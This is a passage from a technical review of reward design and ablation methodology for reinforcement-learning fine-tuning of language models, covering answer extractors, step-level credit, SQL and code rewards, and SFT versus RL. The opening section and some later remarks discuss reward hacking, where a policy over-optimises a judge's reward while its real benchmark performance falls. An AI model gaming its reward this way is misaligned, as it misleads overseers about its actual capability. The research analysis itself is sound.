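*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that stopping early can preserve gains that further training would lose. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward had risen sharply. A run with a stronger judge was still improving when it ended at 0.316. Using the stronger judge therefore led to a higher score than stopping the first run at its peak would have, but the stronger judge also cost much more to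 run.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested a substitute for the independent measure, which could help when good judgements are hard to obtain. The substitute was an alarm based on how much the reward model changed each time the researchers refitted it to fresh results. Across 15 refits, the alarm's correlation with the real gap between proxy and executed reward was only 0.06. A single run that doesn't collapse doesn't show that a reward is sound either. Ten training runs against the yes-or-no judge that Gupta and Joshi describe differed only in random seed, yet five collapsed on the MATH benchmark and five did not.

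### How the extractor and decoding change the verdict

Even measured accuracy depends on how a program finds the answer in the text and how the model picks its words. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K shows how much this can matter. The model was prompted to put its final answer in tags, and its responses were scored with three extractors. A lenient one accepted the right number anywhere in the response, another used the last number, and a strict one used only the text inside the tags.

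A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first identified the actual final answer in each of 500 responses. Only 70% of the responses that the lenient extractor accepted were correct. The strict extractor was seldom wrong when it accepted a response, but it accepted only 31% of the correct responses because many had no tags. The last-number rule did best, since 96% of the responses it accepted were correct and it accepted 91% of all correct responses.

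Each extractor then served as the reward in a separate GRPO run on 100 problems. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models by two measures. In the first, the model sampled its responses at random, and the last number counted as the answer. In the second, the model always chose the most probable token, and Claude read the answer.

| Extractor used as the reward | Sampled, last number | Most probable token, read by Claude |
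|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.5% | 46% |
| Lenient | 34.3% | 46% |
| Last number | 32.5% | 32% |
| Strict | 28.2% | 48% |

The run trained on the last number gained 6 points by one measure and lost 14 by the other. The measures differ in both extractor and decoding, so the table alone doesn't show which difference caused the disagreement. Decoding probably matters more, because the untrained model scored about 44% by the last-number rule when it always chose the most probable token. Training may have improved the typical sampled response without improving the most probable one.

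Judging the strict run by its own reward gives a third verdict: a large improvement that came mostly from more responses using the tags. Accuracy inside the tags rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. If the tagged answers had been no more accurate than before, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 21.3%, which accounts for 11 of the 17 points.

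The experiment used one seed for each reward, and Claude's test had only 50 questions, so the 14-point loss amounts to seven answers. The experiment therefore can't establish which extractor makes the best reward. The effect of the tags is easier to trust because it follows from how the strict extractor works. To avoid choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results, trainers can fix the extractor and decoding method before training, score the starting model in the same way, and report at least one measure that does not reuse the reward's extractor.

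## Finding out which parts of a reward help

A composite reward can raise accuracy even if some of its components have no effect or do harm. To find out which ones help, researchers run ablations, in which they retrain the model with a component removed, altered or used alone and compare the results. Many published ablations use one run per setting, which is often too few to tell whether a difference comes from the component or from chance.

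### What each design can show

Removing one component of a reward at a time shows how much that component adds when all the others are present. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools, does this by setting each of five components to zero in turn.

Training on one component alone shows whether it is enough by itself. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a policy trained only on its answers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, collapsed into calling tools repeatedly. That run dropped all the auxiliary terms at once, so it shows that at least one of them mattered but not which. Only some of the runs meant to remove one term at a time were finished. A component's effect on its own also may not predict its effect in a mixture, as the five-reward code study found with similarity.

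Trainers can also add reward components one after another. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) starts with a reward for the outcome, then adds a penalty for "spoilers" in the model's plan, then a reward for following the plan. Scores rose at each step on all four models. However, the gain credited to each component depends on the order, because a later component can only add improvements that the earlier ones haven't already produced.

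Varying a component's weight shows how much of it is useful. Shuffling the component's values attaches them to the wrong outputs or steps. If the shuffled values work just as well, the benefit came from more varied rewards, not from any information in the component.

### Two components that cover for each other

Suppose a text-to-SQL reward always includes 1 point for the correct result. Trainers consider adding credit for queries that run and credit for using the right tables. With invented figures, the four possible runs might end like this:

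| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct result only | 60% |
| With credit for running | 66% |
| With credit for the right tables | 66% |
| With both | 66% |

Removing either extra component alone from the full reward doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by six points. This can happen because either component gives enough credit for GRPO to learn from groups with no correct query, so adding the second helps little. A trainer who tested only the single removals could wrongly conclude that both components are useless.

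The fourth run reveals the overlap. If $a_0$ is the accuracy with neither component, $a_A$ and $a_B$ the accuracy with one, and $a_{AB}$ the accuracy with both, the interaction is

$$a_{AB}-a_A-a_B+a_0 = 66-66-66+60=-6.$$

A negative value means the components partly replace each other, and a positive value means they work better together, as TIER's schema and execution checks did. Testing every combination of five components would take 32 runs, so most studies test only a few combinations.

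### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The runs should share a starting model, training questions and a test procedure. They should also have equal compute, which is harder to arrange when one reward component takes a lot of compute to calculate.

Removing a component can also change the reward's scale. GRPO rescales the total reward, so the remaining components gain influence. Dr. GRPO skips that rescaling, so the advantages usually shrink, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. A worse result could then come from slower learning.

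Retuning the training run that uses the simple reward can prevent a gain that tuning alone would match from being credited to a more complex reward. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on prompts the model was expected to solve about half the time raised a small model's accuracy by 1.7 points, while doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised it by 1.9 points.

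All runs need the same stopping rule, fixed in advance. Stopping each run when its training reward is highest is risky, because each variant has a different reward and may have over-optimised it by then. Singh and colleagues took the first test score after each run had used up its budget.

Several seeds are necessary because two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. In one of six exploratory comparisons, Singh and colleagues found that adding an extra reward gave an average gain of 5.1 points over three seeds. When they ran five more seeds, the average gain in those runs was only 0.5 points. Choosing the most promising of several small experiments favours lucky results, so confirming the gain requires new seeds.

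Testing on a single benchmark can also be misleading, because a reward component that seems to hurt on one may help on another. When *Synthesize and Reward* removed the component for correct tool arguments, the model's score rose on one benchmark's multi-turn tasks but fell by 4.2 points on τ²-bench. The paper suggests that the model had started calling tools more aggressively.

The main obstacle to finding out which parts of a reward help is the compute required. In *ReFIne* (2025), one GRPO run took about two days, so the researchers ablated the reward only on their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Such results may not carry over to larger models, which can already do some of what a reward component is meant to train.

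### Parts and structure on SCAN and CFQ

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) studied whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and compared two reward components separately and together. In SCAN, a model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. The length split tests the model on longer sequences than it saw in training. In CFQ, the model turns questions into database queries, and the MCD3 split tests it on combinations of familiar elements that differ sharply from those in training.

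The primitive reward is the share of the reference's distinct elements that appear anywhere in the output. The composition reward replaces each distinct element with a placeholder, which turns JUMP JUMP LTURN into $x_1\,x_1\,x_2$, and measures the share of positions that match. The combined reward is

$$R=0.1\,R_{\text{prim}}+0.2\,R_{\text{comp}}.$$

LTURN LTURN JUMP contains both actions and has the same pattern, so it earns the full 0.3 even though the action in every position is wrong. The formula includes no separate credit for an exact match.

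The table gives exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. All the GRPO runs began after a short stage of SFT.

| Training | SCAN length | CFQ MCD3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.88% | 77.42% |
| Exact-match reward | 18.49% | 81.46% |
| Primitive reward | 20.97% | 81.60% |
| Composition reward | 22.13% | 82.73% |
| Primitive and composition rewards | 23.44% | 83.44% |

The two reward components overlap a good deal. Removing the primitive reward from the pair lowers scores by only 1.3 points on SCAN and 0.7 on CFQ, but training on the primitive reward alone beats SFT by 9.1 and 4.2 points. The SFT model is only a rough stand-in for a run with neither component, since some of the gain may come from GRPO training in general.

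With both rewards, the model averaged 98% on primitives and 92% on composition in the SCAN test, but only 23% of its sequences were completely correct. Partial scores can be high for a wrong output because a long sequence can match the reference at nearly every position and still contain an error.

Fu and Liu ran this ablation only on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, the combined reward scored 21.81% on SCAN and 75.86% on CFQ, slightly below the exact-match reward's 22.68% and 76.54%. The main results are averages of three runs, but without the spread between runs, it is hard to tell whether these differences of less than one point are real. The evidence favours using both components over either one on Llama, but gives no reason to prefer the combined reward to exact match on Qwen.

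### Adding credit for individual steps

Singh and colleagues provide much stronger statistical evidence, from 1,668 training runs. Their basic reward compares the final answer with a gold answer, and every token in a rollout gets the same resulting advantage. A dense reward gives different steps different credit.

To calculate it, the researchers cut each rollout at five points and had the model continue from each cut several times, usually four. If one of four continuations from the first cut reaches the right answer, and three of four from the second, the segment between the cuts gets a credit of 0.5. They centre and rescale these values and add them to the ordinary advantage:

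$$c = A+\alpha w,$$

where $A$ is the rollout's advantage, $w$ the segment's credit and $\alpha$ the weight.

In this study, "reference" means an independent estimate of which changes to the model would make correct answers more likely, made from separate continuations, rather than a gold answer. Before training, the part of the update that only step-level credit could supply pointed in much the same direction as this estimate, with an average cosine of 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

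That looks like a good reason to use the extra credit. In a test with 32 updates per run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO with the outcome reward alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Adding step-level credit changed the result as follows:

| Added credit | Weight $\alpha$ | Seeds | Difference from outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level | 0.25 | 14 | −0.5 points |
| Step-level | 0.5 | 14 | −0.4 |
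| Step-level | 1 | 14 | −0.3 |
| Step-level | 2 | 6 | −6.5 |
| Step-level | 3 | 6 | −6.4 |
| Step-level | 4 | 6 | −10.5 |
| Step-level | 5 | 8 | −12.4 |
| Shuffled | 4 | 5 | −3.8 |
| Shuffled | 5 | 5 | −2.2 |

At the three lowest weights, the credit made a difference of at most three points in either direction. At the two highest weights, every run ended below its starting accuracy. These losses didn't come only from adding large numbers to the advantages, because shuffled credit did 7.4 points better than real credit on the five seeds the two settings share at weight 4. However, shuffling may also have made the updates smaller, since credits in random positions partly cancel out.

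A high weight lets the extra credit override the outcome. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and one of its segments has a credit of 0.6, the segment's total at $\alpha=0.5$ is −0.7, so training makes it less likely. At $\alpha=5$ the total is +2, so training strongly reinforces it. In a right answer with an advantage of +1, the total for a segment with a credit of −0.6 goes from +0.7 to −2. Some of these reversals are desirable, because a wrong solution can contain good steps. But each credit is estimated from a few continuations of limited length, and the reference estimate has similar limits, so close agreement between the two does not rule out shared errors.

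Good alignment also describes only the best direction from the current policy. In the high-weight runs that Singh and colleagues examined, the cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. The researchers consider this consistent with over-optimisation, but their experiments did not isolate the cause.

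Results on Qwen2.5-7B varied more between seeds. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if it finished at least 15 points below its own peak. Three of five runs collapsed at both weight 5 and weight 8, but none of the five with the outcome reward alone did. No run collapsed at weights 12 or 16, so the risk of collapse did not rise steadily with the weight. Weight 5 showed an average gain over the starting model after three seeds, but an average loss after five.

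The extra continuations also took a lot of compute. In a separate set of runs with a lower learning rate, step-level credit beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so the tokens needed for 584 plain GRPO updates were enough for only 50 updates with step-level credit. Step-level credit trailed by 14.3 points when both methods used the same number of tokens, and by 7.8 points when both had the same training time. Versions that used less compute trailed by less, but none of the four variants that got as much training time as plain GRPO beat it.

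### Added components in two text-to-SQL systems

*Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-level credit did help. Its policy, based on Qwen3-8B, builds a complex query from a chain of smaller named queries and runs each one as it goes. A second model, trained on the outcomes of many sampled continuations, predicts how likely each partial chain is to end in the right result. Zhang and colleagues add these scores, as a process reward, to a reward of 1 for matching the gold query's result.

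| Training | BIRD, one query | BIRD, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, outcome and process rewards | 66.0% | 68.7% |

The process reward appears to add 3.4 points. A second table for the same comparison gives 59.6% and 61.8%, a difference of 2.2 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The comparison run is also weak, since GRPO with the outcome reward ended below the SFT model it started from. A better learning rate might have narrowed the gap. The paper's standard deviations measure how much accuracy varied between training steps, not between seeds.

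The formula adds up the process scores over all the steps in the chain. If every step scores 0.8, a wrong query built in six steps earns 4.8 at its first step, while a right one built in three earns 2.4 plus 1. The ablation also doesn't show whether part of the gain came from writing longer chains, but a run that averaged the scores instead would.

The ablation in *ReEx-SQL* removes four of five components in turn. The full reward scored 60.9% on BIRD:

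| Component removed | BIRD accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result and running without error | 54.4% | −6.5 points |
| Tables and columns | 57.8% | −3.1 |
| Exact match with the gold query's text | 58.0% | −2.9 |
| Exploring the database | 59.2% | −1.7 |

Removing any component lowered accuracy, but so did a poor choice of weights. Weighting all five components equally raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.3%, and the best of the five settings reached 63.4%. This 2.5-point range is larger than the effect of removing the exploration reward and close to that of removing two others. Some of the losses may therefore come from changing the balance between the remaining components. The researchers also compared the weights on the same BIRD questions they used for the final result, which favours the winning setting.

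Neither project reports repeated runs with different seeds or tests of its reward ablations on shifted data. *ReEx-SQL* beat a simpler system by 4.7 points on Spider-DK, but that system had a different prompt and could not query the database while reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested their full system on five other benchmarks. When it did not choose among several candidate queries, it beat the *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* model by 1.3 points on three variants of Spider and trailed it by 4.2 on scientific and medical databases. These two systems started from different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the process reward either.

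The results from mathematics and SQL may differ because running a partial query against a database gives the scoring model evidence that a half-finished mathematical solution does not. But the SQL results come from far fewer runs, so it is too early to conclude that step-level credit works better for SQL. In a three-seed pilot, Singh and colleagues scored mathematical steps with an existing scoring model, and accuracy fell to about 4% even when they included the outcome reward. The same model did no measurable harm when they used it only as a baseline to subtract from the outcome reward.

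### When the reference is a running time

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained Qwen3-32B to write fast programs. Each task comes with a plain program and an expert's faster one. For a correct program that takes time $T$, the main component is

$$\frac{T_{\text{plain}}-T}{T_{\text{plain}}-T_{\text{expert}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the plain program takes ten seconds, the expert's takes two and the policy's takes four, the score is 0.75. Beating the plain program earns another 0.16, and matching the expert another 0.10. Programs that fail get between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far they get before failing, and every correct program gets at least 0.15.

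The researchers trained each variant once and tested it on 306 tasks of kinds not included in training. They also measured running times on a different benchmark, EffiBench-X, using only the problems that both the trained model and the starting model solved.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than plain program | Time saved on EffiBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.1% | 8.2% | – |
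| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 3.9% |
| Without bonus for beating the plain program | 40.5% | 32.0% | −0.3% |
| Without bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% | −0.3% |
| Without ranking of failures | 39.5% | 31.1% | −2.9% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 1.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | not given |

Training with the full reward produced far more fast programs than training with correctness alone, while the number of correct programs rose much less. This is what one would expect if the running-time components trained the policy to favour faster code.

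The results of removing parts of the reward are harder to believe. Dropping the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert led to 45 fewer correct programs out of 306, although the bonus only ranks programs that are already correct. If a group has one correct program and seven equal failures, GRPO gives the correct one the same advantage with or without the bonus. All three variants with a part removed also ended about ten points below the variant rewarded for correctness alone. Differences between single training runs, or the rule of stopping at the peak of each variant's own training reward, may explain much of this. Jing and colleagues say that the results can't establish that each component is necessary.

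Unlike the SQL studies, the test on EffiBench-X compares the ablated rewards on shifted data. The full reward saved the most time, and its programs were faster on 57.9% of shared problems. But the gain is small, and the researchers don't show that it is statistically significant. The test also leaves out the correctness-only model, which would be the most useful comparison because training on correctness alone might save some time too.

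Replacing the expert's time with the time of a correct GPT-5.4 program lowered the share of correct programs only to 50.3%, and 42.8% still beat the plain program. If that result holds with more seeds, trainers could use the method without paying experts to optimise every task.

### A minimal ablation plan

For a correctness reward with two proposed additions, A and B, six settings cover the main questions:

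| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | The result to beat |
| Correctness only, with the learning rate retuned | Whether faster learning explains the gain |
| Correctness and A | What A adds alone |
| Correctness and B | What B adds alone |
| Correctness, A and B | Whether A and B overlap or reinforce each other |
| Correctness and shuffled A | Whether A's information matters |

Trainers can shuffle a score that applies to a whole response by swapping its values among the rollouts for one prompt. This keeps the scores' average and spread but breaks their link with quality. If B still appears to help after the first comparisons, it also needs a shuffled run.

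Each setting should use the same seeds, so that trainers can compare runs in pairs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ the smallest gain worth having, an 80% chance of detecting that gain takes roughly

$$n\approx 8\,(s/\delta)^2$$

seeds, plus about two when the answer is small. In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, $s$ was 1.2 points. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points would then take about 18 seeds, and a gain of two points about five. Their 32-update runs were noisier, and even 14 seeds could reliably detect only differences of 2.5 to 3.5 points. A short pilot can supply a rough value for $s$.

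The main measure should be task accuracy on new questions, with tokens and training time held equal. Trainers should also test on at least one shifted dataset and record how many runs collapse.

Component A is worth keeping if it beats the retuned correctness reward by at least $\delta$ on average, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, and a shuffled version of A does clearly worse. Accuracy on the shifted data should also not fall by more than a margin set beforehand. If A helps only when B is absent, whichever of the two takes fewer resources is enough.

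Trainers should write this rule down before they see the results. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) kept a component that rewards reasoning that is faithful to the answer, even though removing it had counterintuitive effects. The researchers argue that models trained without it may exploit weaknesses in the test scores. That is a fair reason to keep a component with a purpose other than accuracy, but the ablation then has to measure directly whether the component achieves that purpose.

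## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation of the same references

Trainers who have good references can train the model to reproduce them, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), instead of using a reward. Results so far are mixed. SWE-RL fixed more software issues than its SFT version, but SFT beat the BLEU reward on two Qwen models when both had the same number of update steps. SFT and reinforcement learning are mathematically closer than the popular claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises implies. In later experiments, much of the generalisation gap behind that claim came from the prompts, the choice of checkpoint and the training data.

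### Imitation written as a reward

Reinforcement learning moves the policy along the policy gradient, which is an average over outputs that the policy itself would write:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$. SFT moves the policy along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which involves only the reference $y^*$. To compare the two, write the SFT direction as a sum over all outputs in which every term except the reference is zero, then multiply and divide by the policy's probability:

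$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the reward

$$R_{\text{SFT}}(y)=\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this result to explain why SFT might generalise poorly. The numerator is an exact-match reward for the whole text, so a correct solution with different wording gets no reward. The denominator makes the reward larger when the policy is less likely to write the reference.

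Suppose the policy would write one reference half the time and another once in 1,000 tries. With a plain exact-match reward, the first succeeds in 50% of samples and the second in 0.1%, so their average weights in the update are 0.5 and 0.001. Dividing each reward by the reference's probability, as SFT in effect does, raises the rewards to 2 and 1,000 and makes both average weights 1. SFT therefore gives the rare reference as much weight as the common one. This lets SFT teach things that reinforcement learning would never find by sampling, but it also moves the policy towards wording far from its own.

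SFT calculates the average exactly instead of sampling, so it has none of the noise that a reward of 1,000 in one sample out of 1,000 would cause. Wu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that the huge rewards for rare references make training unstable. The extra weight on rare references is easier to see one token at a time. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the reference token has probability $p$, SFT pushes its raw score up with a force of $1-p$. The push is therefore strongest for the least likely tokens, at 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 compared with 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9.

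### Dynamic fine-tuning

To cancel the division, Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives it. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), minimises

$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(p_t\big)\log p_t,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}),$$

where sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The force on the token's raw score becomes $p(1-p)$.

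| Probability of the reference token | Force under SFT | Force under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

DFT learns most from tokens the model is unsure about and almost nothing from those it considers very unlikely.

The researchers trained several models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

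| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

The smallest Qwen model scored 32.0% after GRPO with four rollouts per question, about the same as after DFT on the written solutions. When trained on its own correct answers, it scored 35.4% with DFT and 24.0% with plain SFT.

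These gains came from multiplying by the probability of each token. The derivation calls for multiplying by the probability of the whole reference, so the gains don't confirm it. Wu and colleagues also tried the whole-reference version, which did far worse. It scored 15.8%, no better than the untrained model, because the probability of a long text is close to zero.

The test may also overstate DFT's benefit. The models sampled their answers at random, and DFT made them less random by raising some tokens' probabilities and lowering others. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, an untrained model's score nearly doubled when it always chose the most probable token instead of sampling. Some of DFT's gain could likewise come from reduced randomness, and testing all the models without sampling would show how much.

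DFT also has a drawback, which is that its formula gives little weight to low-probability tokens, so it hardly trains on facts the model hasn't already learned. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

### Where the slogan came from

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained to turn using compass directions such as "north", then tested using "left" and "right".

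Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through some SFT. The researchers then trained one copy with more SFT and the other with reinforcement learning using PPO, with equal compute for each. Each task had a text version and one with images. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
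| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The same pattern appeared when only the images changed. After training on cards with black suits, accuracy on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

The most quoted result, the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, measures accuracy on single steps rather than completed routes. Such a steep fall suggests that the model kept using the answer format from its training. A model that still answers "north" when the prompt asks for "left" or "right" gets nearly every turn wrong, even if it has identified the correct direction.

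In the card game, the reinforcement-learning reward accepted any valid equation, whereas SFT copied a single one. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage beyond its reward, because the policy could make up to five attempts at each hand and received feedback after each failure that its answer was wrong. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in training, the gain under the changed rule was 0.5 points, compared with 3.0 for five attempts and 6.0 for ten. Accuracy under the changed rule still fell when they used SFT on transcripts containing mistakes and corrections, so the lack of retries doesn't explain SFT's decline.

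Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first. Every run that started from the untrained model failed, because its output rambled and the program could find no answer to reward. When reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with far too much SFT, it couldn't restore accuracy under the changed rule.

### Prompts that never changed

In Chu and colleagues' demonstrations, the rule was the same in every prompt, so the model could learn to imitate them without using the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this caused the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban demonstrations always called the four moves up, down, left and right.

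After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B made no successful moves in Sokoban when the prompt renamed the actions to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then tested a "fake" version in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of those puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

The remedy was to give the moves random names in every training example and explain the names in the prompt. Success with numbered moves rose from 0 to 89%, and success in the fake version fell to 0. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates. "Worked steps" means the demonstrations included reasoning as well as the answer.

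| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger with two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked steps | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
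| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Fixed prompts explain the Sokoban failure well, but not the card-game failure under the rule that Chu and colleagues used. Varying the prompts raised success under that rule only from 6% to 7%, compared with a rise from about 24% to 70% when the face cards all counted as 5 or 7. The difference is that 11, 12 and 13 never appeared as values in training, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the rule, a problem that worked steps solved.

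Supervised fine-tuning with both changes beat reinforcement learning in every column. On Llama-3.1-8B it also did better in nearly every column, but reinforcement learning scored higher with five cards, at 37% against 23%.

This still doesn't establish that imitation is the better method. Lin and colleagues generated the worked steps with a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. The SFT models were therefore imitating the output of reinforcement learning. The comparison also includes no reinforcement-learning run with varied prompts, which might have improved that method's results too. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests they report, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

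### A better checkpoint earlier in training

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, examined checkpoints from before the end of SFT. In the card game, Llama's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined until SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100. Meanwhile, accuracy under the trained rule kept rising and the loss on held-out questions of the trained kind kept falling, so the usual curves didn't show the decline. Reinforcement learning from a late checkpoint recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally didn't exceed the early peak.

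They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, starting reinforcement learning from 16 different checkpoints. Five of them show the pattern:

| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, after SFT | Changed rule, after SFT | Changed rule, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

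GRPO improved results when it started from the middle checkpoints and worsened them when it started from the earliest and latest. In the Llama runs, which used PPO, reinforcement learning helped when the SFT model already answered roughly 40% to 80% of test questions correctly under the trained rule. Jin and colleagues argue that PPO needs a balance of positive and negative rewards to train stably. However, the test had only 234 questions. The best recovery in the table was 13 questions, and the smaller differences could easily be chance.

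Using an early checkpoint instead of reinforcement learning has drawbacks. At checkpoint 100, Qwen solved only a fifth of the questions under the rule it was training on, so a trainer who wants a model that does well under both rules would not choose that checkpoint. Finding the peak also requires test questions with the changed rule, which a trainer may not have.

Jin and colleagues also tried a more realistic sequence, SFT on long mathematical reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average on six other benchmarks, including science questions, instruction following and safety, fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss, raising it to 54.6. They describe 55.3 as the average for the best SFT checkpoint, but that checkpoint's scores are identical to those they give for the model before any training,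 so in this case SFT never helped with the other tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. After 400 steps of GRPO without prior SFT, the same model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 33.9 to 15.2, and its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

### How many solutions each method sees

GRPO with eight rollouts per question learns from eight attempts, whereas SFT usually gets one solution. In the most recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evened out this imbalance in the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, such as planning and science questions. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

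The SFT solutions came from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the policy that reinforcement learning had produced. With one correct solution per question, about 15,000 in all, SFT matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but not on the other tasks. Using as many correct solutions per question as the policy had found during reinforcement learning, about 39,000 in all, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, to match the total number of rollouts, closed the rest, and SFT on the trained policy's solutions averaged 43.7.

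Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong answers helps because many of these attempts contain sound steps before the mistake. When they replaced about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones, the average was 43.4, so the wrong ones at least did no harm.

Imitating a mixture of solutions, 90% from the trained policy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture tied with reinforcement learning (42.6 against 42.5). Imitating only Qwen3-14B's solutions gave Qwen3-8B-Base a score of 39.7, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model.

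Some of the original gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10, the model scored 9.2 before training and 1.1 after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question. The drop to 1.1 suggests that the scoring program usually couldn't find an answer in the expected form. The model scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning, which may be partly because more of its answers were in that form.

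Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that larger datasets contain more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 in total. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. Data with one solution per question from the trained policy covered 101 methods, and data with eight covered 132. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often on other tasks and got more questions right with them. The increase in coverage is limited evidence of greater variety, because a dataset eight times as large will have more methods above a fixed threshold of 100 even if the mix of methods is unchanged.

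### A theorem about rare methods

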